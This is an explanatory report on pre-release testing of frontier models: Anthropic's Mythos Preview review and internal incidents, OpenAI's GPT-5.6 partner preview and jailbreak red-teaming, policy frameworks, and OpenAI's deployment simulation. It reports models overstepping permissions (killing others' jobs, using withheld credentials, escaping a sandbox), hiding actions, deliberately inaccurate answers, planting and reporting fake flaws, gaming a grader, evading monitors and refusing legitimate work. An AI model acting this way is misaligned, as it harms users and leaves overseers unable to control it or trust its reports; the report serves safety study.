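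The interviews suggest some reasons the applications needed work, though VentureBeat did not ask which parts needed it. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the file-storage company Box, told Marshall that engineers tailor their software to the model they start with, and a new one may act differently. Box therefore tests each model together with its harness, the code that gives the model instructions and controls which tools it can use. PayPal had trained some models further on its own examples but later did less of this, partly because it had to repeat the training whenever it changed models.

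Other data seem to show much faster changes, but VentureBeat asked only about replacing a model in a live system. Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs a gateway through which developers send requests to many models. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* reports that teams on this gateway adopt new models within days, and that use of a typical model peaks within four weeks of launch. A team can try a new model in a new project or coding tool without replacing anything.

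Customers can also add a new model while keeping the old one. Harvey planned to offer Opus 4.6 in a menu of models in the days after launch, so clients whose work depended on an older model would not have to switch immediately. This makes a quick launch less risky for Harvey, even if moving all its work to the new model would take weeks.

Besides new abilities, a customer has to consider regressions, which are tasks that worked with the old model and fail with the new one. The customer's benchmarks and past bugs are well suited to finding regressions because they come from its own product and it already knows how the old model did on them. If a test fails, its engineers can fix the problem or decide to wait. A general search for dangerous behaviour would need other skills and tests, and would take time the company needs to get its product ready.

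Bolt's post *7 things Opus 4.7 does better than 4.6* explains that the company runs every new model through its own tests before users can choose it. A model that fails stays out of Bolt.new, but Anthropic can still release it to everyone else. A model may also score higher on these tests if it adds a login page that nobody requested.

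## What internal use of Claude Mythos Preview found and outside partners did not

On 24 February 2026, less than three weeks after releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave its staff an early version of a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Over the next six weeks, employees and automated monitors caught the model behaving recklessly in ways that a one-day safety review had missed. Some outside organisations also tried it, and none reported a serious incident of this kind. Anthropic describes both groups' experience in the system card it published on 7 April.

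### The 24-hour review

Early in training, Anthropic saw signs that Mythos Preview would be very capable. With previous models, it had let staff use a snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Staff could then connect the model to Claude Code and let it work with little supervision. This time Anthropic worried that a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions, could do damage from inside the company's systems. For 24 hours, Anthropic kept the first usable version out of coding agents and similar tools and gave access only to a small group of testers.

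Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran about a dozen quick checks in parallel. In one, another model put Mythos Preview through simulated conversations and tasks meant to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers repeated this check while suppressing internal activity they associate with the model recognising that it is being tested. They also gave the model a week of real requests that staff had sent to coding agents, and looked for signs that it was deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Security staff tried to persuade it to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and would let someone run it elsewhere.

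The model refused to steal when tested, even under pressure. The testers found no evidence that it consistently pursued harmful goals of its own, and research leaders then allowed staff to use it in coding agents. However, the testers also found that the model sometimes claimed to have completed steps it had skipped, or handed in a mathematical proof it knew was wrong. It was also better than its predecessor at carrying out a secret extra task without a monitor noticing.

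### What staff found afterwards

Anthropic observed "a few dozen significant incidents" during internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. Usually the model was trying to finish a difficult task and did something reckless that the user had not allowed. When a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation that no longer produced useful results, it shut down every similar evaluation on the system, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another employee asked for help preparing some code, and the model posted the result on a public web page. Early versions also obtained login credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld and changed files they had no permission to edit.

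In less than 0.001% of interactions in internal testing, early versions of the model tried to hide what they had done. In one case, the model came across the exact answer to an estimation question through a method its instructions prohibited. It then worked out an answer itself and reasoned that its final figure must not be too accurate. Researchers studied the model's internal activity during such episodes and found patterns linked to concealment and avoiding suspicion. They concluded that these early versions were aware that their actions were deceptive.

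One of the most serious incidents happened during a behavioural test rather than ordinary work. A simulated user told an early version of the model to try to break out of a closed computer and send a message to the researcher running the test. It succeeded, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email. The model then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked.

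Anthropic believes even these early versions took unwanted actions less often than Opus 4.6. They still posed more risk, because a more capable model can do more damage and because staff gave it more access and less supervision. The company compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients on more dangerous climbs. A customer who gives the model easy tasks and checks each step may therefore see none of the behaviour that worried Anthropic.

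Automated monitoring uncovered several of the worst incidents. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the model published the same day as the system card, an older Claude model reviews most of what coding agents do for staff, after the fact, and passes the most worrying cases to researchers. The monitoring also found several cases of dishonesty that nobody had noticed. Twice, Mythos Preview deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The monitor flagged both incidents, but a later filter dropped them before they reached a researcher, probably because Anthropic had designed the filter to detect other kinds of danger.

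Employees are also in a good position to catch the model's faults. Anthropic says its staff know the mistakes the model commonly makes, such as writing insecure code or overstating research results, and usually review its work. An outside partner trying the model for the first time would not have this experience.

### Why the review missed the worst behaviour

Anthropic gives several reasons. The worst behaviour was so rare that testers would have needed very many sessions to see it. It also tended to appear in long sessions on networked computers, and Anthropic's automated tester struggles to simulate hours of believable work. The team also had only 24 hours, so it concentrated on the most blatant failures.

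The small number of testers was also a problem. Anthropic limited access because it did not yet know whether the model was safe, but a small group could not try it on nearly as many kinds of work as the whole company later did. A longer review would not have solved this. Any developer that limits early access to a few customers for safety will likewise learn less about what the model will do for everyone else.

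Before staff began using the model, Anthropic's monitoring during training had shown forms of reward hacking that loosely resembled the later incidents, but Anthropic could not tell whether the model would do similar things in real use. Across all of training, the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. In every case Anthropic observed, the model used the access only to complete its task.

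IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis from a security policy institute, describes the review as an important detail that others had overlooked, but notes that the worst behaviour emerged only in later internal use. Anthropic still thinks the review was worth doing and plans to repeat it for future models. The review was a reasonable check for obvious danger, such as a model willing to steal its own weights, but much weaker evidence about how the model would behave during weeks of varied work.

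### Release through Project Glasswing

Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available, mainly because of its skill at cybersecurity. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers with little human help, which would be as useful to attackers as to defenders. MeriTalk quotes the company as saying that it had not specifically trained the model to do this, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic also says that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks, did not require it to withhold the model.

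Anthropic limited the release to organisations that would use the model to find and fix weaknesses in important software. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven outside partners. Three are large cloud providers (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), two design chips (NVIDIA and Broadcom), and three sell security or networking products (Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Cisco). The others are Apple, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. The terms restricted all of them to cybersecurity work, such as searching code for flaws or testing how well a system withstands an attack.

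Partners paid little or nothing at first because Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, which it expected to cover substantial use during the preview. After that, they would pay $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups, including $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation. A partner with free access to a scarce model has some reason to avoid criticising the supplier publicly, but it could still report faults privately.

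Many partners had already used Mythos Preview for several weeks when Anthropic announced the project. The system card also mentions a small pilot with outside users. It does not name them, but they probably include some of these partners.

Drawing on what it had learned from internal use, Anthropic urged outside users not to deploy the model where a reckless action could cause hard-to-reverse harm, and to be cautious about leaving it unmonitored where it could do significant damage. It also warned them not to rely entirely on Claude Code's auto mode, in which automated checks decide whether the agent may take an action. These checks appeared to reduce the risk substantially, but early versions of Mythos Preview had sometimes tried to get around such obstacles.

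Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) reports that partners had found more than 10,000 security flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and required each to meet its security standards before using the model. By then the hardest part of the work was checking and fixing the flaws, because the model could find them faster than people could deal with them. Finding so many flaws was a major success for the partners' purpose, but it is little evidence of whether the model stayed within its limits while it worked.

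Anthropic has continued to restrict access to its most capable models for cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a news page about the Mythos models, access to Mythos 5.1 remained limited to a small set of vetted organisations. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic launched an expanded programme that lets security professionals apply for one of three levels of access, and it is moving the Glasswing partners into one of those levels.

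### Why the partners may have reported nothing

The system card reports in one sentence that Anthropic received no reports of serious alignment incidents from the outside pilot partners, and no alignment concerns beyond those staff had already raised. The card does not explain the difference between the two groups, so the possible explanations here are inferences from what Anthropic published about each.

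The partners may not have found these problems because they had a safer version. Nearly all the significant incidents involved early versions, and Anthropic had improved the model by the time it announced Project Glasswing. But Anthropic had shared some of those early versions with outside pilot users, so this can't be the whole explanation. Nobody outside the company can tell which versions the pilot users had, or for how long.

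The outside partners also used the model less. Anthropic describes internal use as wide and the outside pilot as small. If staff had 40 significant incidents and the partners did one-twentieth as much similar work, the partners could expect only about two. They could easily see none, and they would almost certainly miss the cover-ups in Claude Code, which Anthropic's monitoring found in fewer than one in a million sessions.

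The kind of work may also have mattered. Anthropic's staff used the model for research, engineering and training other models, on systems where it could disrupt colleagues' work. A partner searching a copy of its own code for flaws would give the model fewer opportunities to cause such disruption. Security teams may also be less surprised when a model keeps looking for a way past an obstacle, because they often want it to do that.

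One fault that Anthropic's monitors found would have been especially relevant to the partners. When asked to look for security flaws in software, early versions of the model occasionally inserted a flaw and then reported it as if it had already been there. Anthropic saw this only inside a closed test environment, and it found clearly dishonest behaviour of any kind in fewer than 0.0002% of the model's responses. It found no clear case of this in the final version, so there is little reason to think that many of the partners' 10,000 flaws were fakes. But a partner who received such a report might easily take it for an ordinary false alarm, unless someone compared the code with the original.

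Weaker monitoring of partners' use is probably a large part of the explanation. Anthropic's listed evidence includes feedback from both staff and outside users, but automated analysis only of internal use. Anthropic also ran probes on partners' requests to detect dangerous cybersecurity work, such as building computer worms, but let the requests through because it trusted the partners. Because these probes were designed to detect people misusing the model, they might not detect the model deleting a user's files.

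For other faults, Anthropic depended on someone outside the company noticing and reporting them. Anthropic says it often learns about strange behaviour in released models from thumbs-down ratings, emails and posts on social media. A partner might not notice that the model had used the wrong credentials if it completed the task correctly. A partner might also treat a security incident on its own systems as confidential, though no published evidence suggests that any partner withheld one.

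The final model may also have been much better behaved. Anthropic's staff used it too, and the company's monitoring found no misbehaviour as severe as in earlier versions. This improvement would explain why partners had few problems with the final version, but not why pilot users had none with the earlier ones. Less use and weaker monitoring are the most likely reasons the pilot users had none. The lack of reports from partners is therefore only weak evidence that Mythos Preview was safe, and Anthropic's internal monitoring is better evidence that it had improved.

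### How Anthropic changed the model and its tests

Anthropic changed how it trained Mythos Preview several times in response to the incidents. It describes some of these changes as among its most effective, and the final model as "greatly improved". The most common complaint from staff about the final version was a milder form of the same fault, in which the model pushed ahead with a task when it should have waited for a person to help. The model also still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake.

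Staff had also reported more ordinary problems, most of which improved before the release. Early versions wrote technical explanations so full of jargon that even experts had trouble reading them. They sometimes refused legitimate research tasks or responded to requests that nobody had made. As they neared the limit on how much text they could handle at once, they spent too much effort documenting their progress. An outside customer could have found any of these faults in a few days, since they appear in ordinary answers and are easy to notice.

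Both early and final versions of the model very occasionally put confidential material on publicly accessible web pages to show it to staff. Anthropic saw no malicious intent in these cases. It added classifiers and network controls to catch or prevent such transfers, which was quicker than training the model to recognise every service that might expose a document.

Anthropic also made its tests more like real work. In its main automated audit, an investigator model invents situations and tries to draw bad behaviour out of the model being tested. The investigator can now give that model real tools on an isolated computer, sometimes with copies of Anthropic's own code and recordings of earlier staff sessions. Anthropic added tests for destructive actions too. In one, researchers have the new model continue past Claude Code sessions from a point partway through.

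Anthropic kept using the incidents to test its next models. For Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, it told the investigator to continue some of the real sessions in which a model had acted recklessly. It also added 23 scenarios that begin with real staff sessions, chosen because they gave the model especially good opportunities to undermine the company or its safety work. These are a small part of an audit with about 1,300 scenarios, but they address the weakness Anthropic had found in its 24-hour review, because a real session already contains the long, messy history that is hard to invent.

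Using incidents for both training and testing is risky because a model could learn to behave well in the situations its trainers know about but still behave badly in others. A test built from situations similar to the known ones would then make the model look safer than it is. Anthropic says its evaluations don't share prompts, tools or detailed scenarios with its training, which reduces the problem. Continued monitoring of real work is a better check because nobody designs the tasks to resemble the earlier incidents.

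For the next 24-hour review, Anthropic plans to rehearse the tests on an earlier snapshot so that staff do not lose time to technical problems. It also plans to run more of the tests inside the coding agents that people use. Anthropic admits it made errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security while developing Mythos Preview. It does not think these errors were dangerous at this level of capability, but says the same standard of work would not be good enough for more capable models.

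The published changes to the model all came from staff use, monitoring or formal tests, but the partners influenced the project in other ways. Anthropic says it decided to expand access after several weeks of work with partners, software maintainers and the US government. It also began offering trusted security teams the tools it had built to help partners find flaws, and planned to put more of its effort into helping people fix them.

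### What outside testers found

Some outsiders did find worrying behaviour in early versions, but they were testers instructed to look for it. Andon Labs tested Mythos Preview in a simulated business, as it had Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that an early version, when told to maximise profits, was substantially more aggressive than Opus 4.6 and did things the older model never did.

Another outside group gave an early version a record of AI research in which the model appeared to have already started undermining the work in small ways, then let it continue. The early version was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to keep up the sabotage. The testers had written the sabotage into the record themselves, so the result does not show how often the model would start sabotaging work unprompted. A business customer would have no reason to set up such a test, however long it used the model.

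### Pilot evidence in Anthropic's other system cards

Anthropic's system cards have relied mainly on its own staff for evidence from pilot use. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, the part of the card on pilot use covers only internal use. Anthropic collected hundreds of observations from employees and used an older model to check about 10% of the new model's actions in Claude Code. This check found a few risky actions, such as writing code with weaker security settings than the user intended, or sending changes to an internal system without being explicitly asked. The model did not try to hide any of these actions.

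Anthropic used almost the same method for Opus 4.6 five months later, and added a brief report on customers. For Mythos Preview it greatly extended its monitoring of internal use, but again said very little about outside users. The extra monitoring makes the three models hard to compare, because Anthropic may have found more incidents with Mythos Preview partly because it checked a much larger share of a more capable model's work.

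The card for Opus 4.8 contains more feedback from pilot users. Anthropic lists complaints from staff and outside users together, including overconfidence, a bad tone in refusals, and unnecessary pauses to ask questions. Users also complained that the model sometimes told people to go to bed, and that it deleted files when this was "only debatably necessary" for the task. Such deletions could be a minor annoyance or a serious loss, and a customer's report of one would be valuable evidence of the kind of recklessness that Mythos Preview had shown. But Anthropic doesn't say which group made which complaint, or how many people did.

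The monitoring results for Opus 4.8 come entirely from internal use. The monitor caught the model trying to get around website restrictions during evaluations in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it checked. In another case, the model tried to fool an automated grader that kept prompting it to continue. It planned to stop using the word "failed" and fill the record with successful results until the grader could no longer see the failures.

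The worst of these incidents with Opus 4.8 were less serious than those with Mythos Preview. Anthropic cautions that this may be partly because staff used Opus 4.8 less before its release. The same caution applies much more strongly to customer pilots, which usually involve even less use.

In a later system card, Anthropic again divides the evidence from pilot use into informal reports and monitoring of internal deployment. The summary of its findings on Opus 5 also cites internal monitoring. Using internal monitoring makes sense because the company can read its employees' sessions and trace what happened without asking a customer for confidential records. Monitoring real work also avoids the problem of evaluation awareness.

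Staff use still covers a limited range of situations. Anthropic acknowledges that staff use may be less varied than its artificial tests, and that some faults may appear only in strange or extreme circumstances. In one exercise, its researchers trained a model to put bugs into code only under particular conditions, and the auditors failed to discover this. Staff would not have triggered the fault in their normal work either, unless they had started using a new tool or a new way of running the model. A customer who already worked that way might have encountered the fault in its first week. Anthropic's monitoring system could detect the bad behaviour when it occurred, but for the models in these system cards, Anthropic reported using it only on its own staff's work.

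## The release of GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved partners

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI began a limited release of its GPT-5.6 models to about 20 organisations. Nearly 200 partners had tried GPT-5.5 before its release two months earlier. The new models were Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI made them generally available on 9 July.

According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company showed the US government its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch, and the government asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners.

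It is less clear how much say officials had over the list. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the Trump administration approved the partners. A remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supports the AP's report. According to TechCentral, he wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers". Neither OpenAI's statement nor the AP story shows whether officials added or removed any names, and OpenAI did not publish the list.

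OpenAI offered the models through its API and Codex, its coding tool. The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet* cites a Bloomberg report that the 20 partners got access through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that approved organisations could also use versions with relaxed safeguards.

### OpenAI's reasons and its objection

In tests on the code behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not put together a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore judged that Sol was below "Critical", the highest level in its risk framework. OpenAI's own stated reasons for releasing GPT-5.6 in phases with stronger safeguards were the size of the jump in the model's abilities and the uncertainty left by benchmarks, which can't cover every way people might use a model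 or combine it with other tools.

OpenAI objected to making this kind of government access the long-term default, because it keeps new tools from developers, businesses, people defending computer networks, and partners abroad. The company accepted it as a short-term step and the best route to a wide release within weeks. OpenAI also had reason to take the request seriously, since a government order two weeks earlier had led Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline.

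Altman's distinction between testing a model and choosing its customers is useful. Officials may know about threats that a company does not, and may have good reason to give a power grid operator access before attackers get it. But customers chosen for their trustworthiness may be poor at finding faults. The chosen companies can also build on the new model before their competitors, which gives other companies a reason to lobby for a place.

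### What OpenAI wanted the preview to test

OpenAI trained the GPT-5.6 models to refuse dangerous requests and added automated checks that run while a model is answering. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes a new kind of classifier for Sol and Terra that monitors the model's internal activity. If the activity suggests harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a second check decides whether to block it. OpenAI can also review an account's conversations together, because a series of requests may look more suspicious than any one of them.

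These checks can block legitimate work. A security engineer at a bank might ask the model to reproduce a flaw in the bank's own software so that her team can fix it, and an attacker might type almost the same request. OpenAI warned users to expect some delays and wrongly blocked requests. It said the preview was partly meant to show whether legitimate users could "complete normal work reliably and efficiently", and it planned to use their feedback to reduce unnecessary blocks before the wider release.

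Even 20 partners could provide a lot of evidence about wrongful blocks. If each sent 500 requests a day for thirteen days, and the safeguards wrongly blocked one request in 1,000, the partners would run into about 130 wrongful blocks. An engineer whose legitimate request is blocked can recognise the mistake at once and has good reason to complain. However, any partner that used a version with relaxed safeguards would have met fewer of these blocks than the public later would.

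The preview was a much weaker test of whether the safeguards stop attackers, because employees of trusted organisations had little reason to trick the model into writing malware.

OpenAI was also working with enterprise customers on ways to detect misuse without compromising their privacy, and on safety controls that customers could run themselves. These measures could help where zero data retention prevents OpenAI from checking later whether a block was a mistake.

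### How OpenAI deals with a new jailbreak

A jailbreak is a prompt or series of prompts that gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. OpenAI says it has a rapid-response process to reproduce, assess, prioritise and fix newly discovered jailbreaks, and that it then adds them to its evaluations to test later systems for similar failures.

The two system cards partly describe these steps. A tester first has to show that a jailbreak works on several examples. OpenAI then tries promising jailbreaks on longer cybersecurity tasks, because one that makes the model much less competent is of little use to an attacker. The company prioritizes universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests with little change. A serious cyberattack can take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, and an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each one would make slow progress.

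OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on AI chips for automated red-teaming. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity test when OpenAI used the best universal jailbreak it had found, and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's abilities. With the safeguards on, an attacker using the jailbreak could still solve 10.0% of the tasks. That figure fell to zero after OpenAI added more protections.

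That is a good result against one jailbreak, but it doesn't show that a slightly different one would fail. It also came before the preview, since OpenAI reported it in its 26 June card.

OpenAI describes this process only for jailbreaks. Its preview announcement describes no similar procedure for partners who find that the model has overwritten a file or misread a contract. OpenAI may well have one, but a reader can't tell how it would rank these faults against jailbreaks or whether it would turn them into tests for the next model.

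### What changed before 9 July

When OpenAI made the models generally available, it said that expert organisations and trusted partners had helped it "pressure-test defenses" and strengthen the safeguards during the preview. But its launch announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), gives no example of a fault that a partner found or a change made in response. The updated *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has no section on the partners' experience, and its account of the safeguards credits specific findings to other testers.

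Four private red-teaming organisations had access from 3 June, more than three weeks before the preview began. They looked for universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI let them see much more than a customer could, including the reasoning of the system that decides what to block and, immediately after each attempt, the classifiers' labels. OpenAI says it improved its policies and safeguards as their reports came in, and dealt with all their findings before launch.

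The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had similar access. It found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. The jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's abilities intact, and some let it carry out long tasks such as searching for security flaws and developing ways to exploit them. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks, but AISI expected more testing to uncover similar ones.

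AISI's results are the best published argument for limiting access during those weeks, because they show that the safeguards still had serious gaps. They also suggest that some of these gaps remained on 9 July. An ordinary attacker would probably need longer than AISI did, since they couldn't see how the safeguards reached their decisions.

The monitoring results in the two cards differ slightly but do not show clear progress. OpenAI measures recall, the share of risky cases its monitoring system catches in a deliberately difficult set. For cybersecurity, overall recall was 81.6% in the June card and 80.6% in the July card. Recall rose from 71.6% to 74.9% for users' prompts and fell from 81.0% to 79.8% for the model's responses. The biology figures stayed the same. OpenAI does not explain the differences, which are small enough that they may mean little. A fix for one jailbreak might not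 affect these scores.

Recall also doesn't count harmless requests that are wrongly blocked, which is the mistake partners were best placed to find. A system that blocked every request would have perfect recall. For biology, OpenAI publishes a measure of how often the model itself avoids refusing harmless requests, and Sol scored 98.9% against 91.7% for GPT-5.5. The safeguards section has no matching figure for cybersecurity, where the bank's engineer would have met this problem.

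By launch, OpenAI reported that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. It acknowledged that the safeguards could interfere with harmless work, and it let people using ChatGPT and Codex retry a prompt on a less capable model. The partners' complaints may have led to the retry option, but OpenAI doesn't say so. Because the reported figure compares Sol with earlier models, it doesn't measure what changed during the preview.

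OpenAI found in testing that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user wanted in coding tasks, though it rarely did so. On a test of whether models leave users' changes and data alone, Sol scored 0.83 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.88. OpenAI had previously relied on extra cautious instructions to prevent this kind of damage, but it trained the GPT-5.6 models to avoid it. Business customers working on their own code could easily have come across the problem, but OpenAI had already found it in earlier testing and described it on the first day of the preview.

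The customer comments in the launch announcement are about performance. Lovable, the app-building company that had also tried Opus 4.6, said GPT-5.6 used roughly 25% fewer steps than the previous model and got stuck in 15% fewer runs. The president of Cursor, which makes a code editor, praised the model's persistence and efficiency. OpenAI doesn't say whether either company was among the approved partners.

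OpenAI has not published what the partners found, so outsiders have no good way to judge how much the preview improved the model. The partners may have told OpenAI a great deal in private.

### The executive order and its 30 days

The preview came soon after President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity on 2 June. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), officials had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask the government whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model", give the government early access to it, and work with officials to choose trusted partners. Officials would use a classified process to measure models' cybersecurity abilities and decide which models were covered.

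News reports differ on whether the government gets access before a model's public release or before its release to trusted partners. The Associated Press described a review of up to 30 days before public release. NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* opens with a similar description but then quotes the clause, which gives the government access for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners".

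So the 30 days come before the first trusted partners get the model. General availability follows a partner stage whose length the clause doesn't set. A developer that used all 30 days and then ran a thirteen-day preview like OpenAI's would release its model to the public 43 days after the government first got access.

The period is also a maximum. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14.

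OpenAI could not have followed this timetable in full for GPT-5.6. Thirty days before the preview was 27 May, six days before Trump signed the order. Officials also had not finished the framework when the preview began. OpenAI was responding to a direct request while the government worked out a regular procedure.

The order does not make the review compulsory. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause saying the order must not be read as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance. But a voluntary process can still have a lot of influence, as with GPT-5.6, which OpenAI began releasing to the public after the administration approved it (Quartz, 2026). The order could make this influence more regular, since it effectively gives the government a role in deciding who gets early access, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets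 Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*.

### Staged access under the EU Code of Practice

The European Union takes a different approach in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The Code's safety and security chapter covers the most capable models, those that the EU's AI Act treats as posing systemic risk. Companies that sign it commit to safety measures that suit the model and how they release it. One example is staged access, in which a developer might limit its API to vetted users at first, then let in more people as it learns from monitoring the model in use. The Code does not require signatories to choose this measure over others.

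Signatories commit more firmly to monitoring the model after release. They agree to gather information about what it can do, how it tends to behave and what effects it has, so that they can judge whether its risks are still acceptable. Suggested methods include collecting user feedback, setting up channels for reporting problems, and paying people who find faults. Signatories also agree to give independent outside evaluators suitable access to the model, free of charge, for this work.

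Signing the Code is voluntary, and OpenAI has signed it. The AI Act is binding, so a developer that doesn't sign the Code must still assess and reduce systemic risks, and show in some other way that it is doing so.

The Code's staged access is closer to customer testing than the American order is, because it links wider access to what the developer has learned from use. Under the order, the government can study a model before any partner tries it, and the 30 days can end even if no one has learned much. In its preview announcement, OpenAI promised wider access "in the coming weeks" but set no target that the safeguards or the partners' results had to meet first.

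### Restricting misuse and looking for faults

A developer that mainly wants to restrict misuse should choose a few organisations it trusts and check who is using their accounts. Project Glasswing was largely this kind of release. The developer can count a few uneventful weeks as a success, because the aim is to keep a dangerous tool away from attackers while defenders use it. It can also restrict only part of a model, as with GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity functions.

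To find faults, the developer would need a more varied group of customers. A security company might test the model hard on code but never ask it to summarise a medical record or reconcile a set of accounts. Some customers should be inexperienced, because they will give vague instructions and connect the model to badly organised systems, as many people will after general release. The developer also needs to see what happens when customers use the model, or at least ask them regularly. If 200 varied customers reported no faults in two weeks, the developer should first suspect that its reporting system had failed.

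The GPT-5.6 preview partly served both purposes. OpenAI wanted to learn about wrongful blocks, and trusted security teams were a sensible group to ask. For most other faults, about 20 partners chosen with government involvement were a poor substitute for the much larger group that had tried GPT-5.5. OpenAI could have made the results more useful, without naming any partners, by publishing how many requests they sent, how many wrongful blocks they reported and how many of those it had fixed by 9 July.

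## OpenAI's replay of past conversations with an unreleased model

On 16 June 2026, ten days before the GPT-5.6 preview began, OpenAI published Deployment Simulation, a method for testing a new model on real requests without letting any customer use it. The company takes old ChatGPT conversations, removes one of the replies and has the unreleased model write a new one. This is similar to a shadow test, but it uses stored conversations instead of live requests.

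OpenAI wanted better estimates of how often a new model would misbehave after release. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), the usual safety tests may cover too few situations, and models often recognise them as tests. Many of these tests also use prompts that people wrote or picked because they were likely to make a model misbehave. A model's failure rate on such prompts doesn't directly measure how often it will fail after release, when most requests are for ordinary things such as recipes or help with spreadsheets.

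### The five steps

First, OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model and deletes everything after the chosen message in each conversation. Suppose someone asked ChatGPT to explain a tenancy agreement, got an answer, and then asked whether the landlord could raise the rent. If OpenAI picks the question about rent, it keeps that question and everything before it.

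Second, the new model answers the question about rent, using software and tools as close as possible to those in the real ChatGPT. It writes only one reply. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve OpenAI's estimates.

Third, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI has not seen before. Fourth, the researchers add any new kind to their list of known misbehaviour and estimate how common each kind will be. They write instructions for a grader, another AI model that labels each reply, and then leave the instructions unchanged. If the grader flags 20 replies in 100,000, OpenAI forecasts that rate for the released model.

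Fifth, after the release, OpenAI runs the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with its forecasts. This comparison can show that a forecast was wrong, which is much harder to do with a customer's comment that a model seems more reliable.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason in writing before they answer. The researchers tracked 20 categories of fault. Eleven cover harmful content and conversations, such as hate, help with violence, or encouraging a user to depend on the model emotionally. The other nine include inventing tool results and claiming to have finished work that the model has not done.

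The researchers measured the error of a forecast as max(r1/r2, r2/r1), where r1 is the forecast rate and r2 is the rate they observed after release. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast of either half or twice the observed rate scores 2. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for a fault called calculator hacking. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and observed 35.2, so the forecast was wrong by a factor of about 21.

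Most forecasts were much better. The median error across the releases was 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the post that introduced the method. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Fault | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
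| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The simulation predicted almost exactly how far the rate of lying about tools would rise, even though the rate had more than tripled since GPT-5.2. But it also predicted that made-up facts would become about half as common, when they actually became more common.

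Knowing whether a fault will become more or less common may be enough to make a launch decision. The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of difficult real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These prompts cover nine of the categories. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the observed rate in one of these nine categories rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%).

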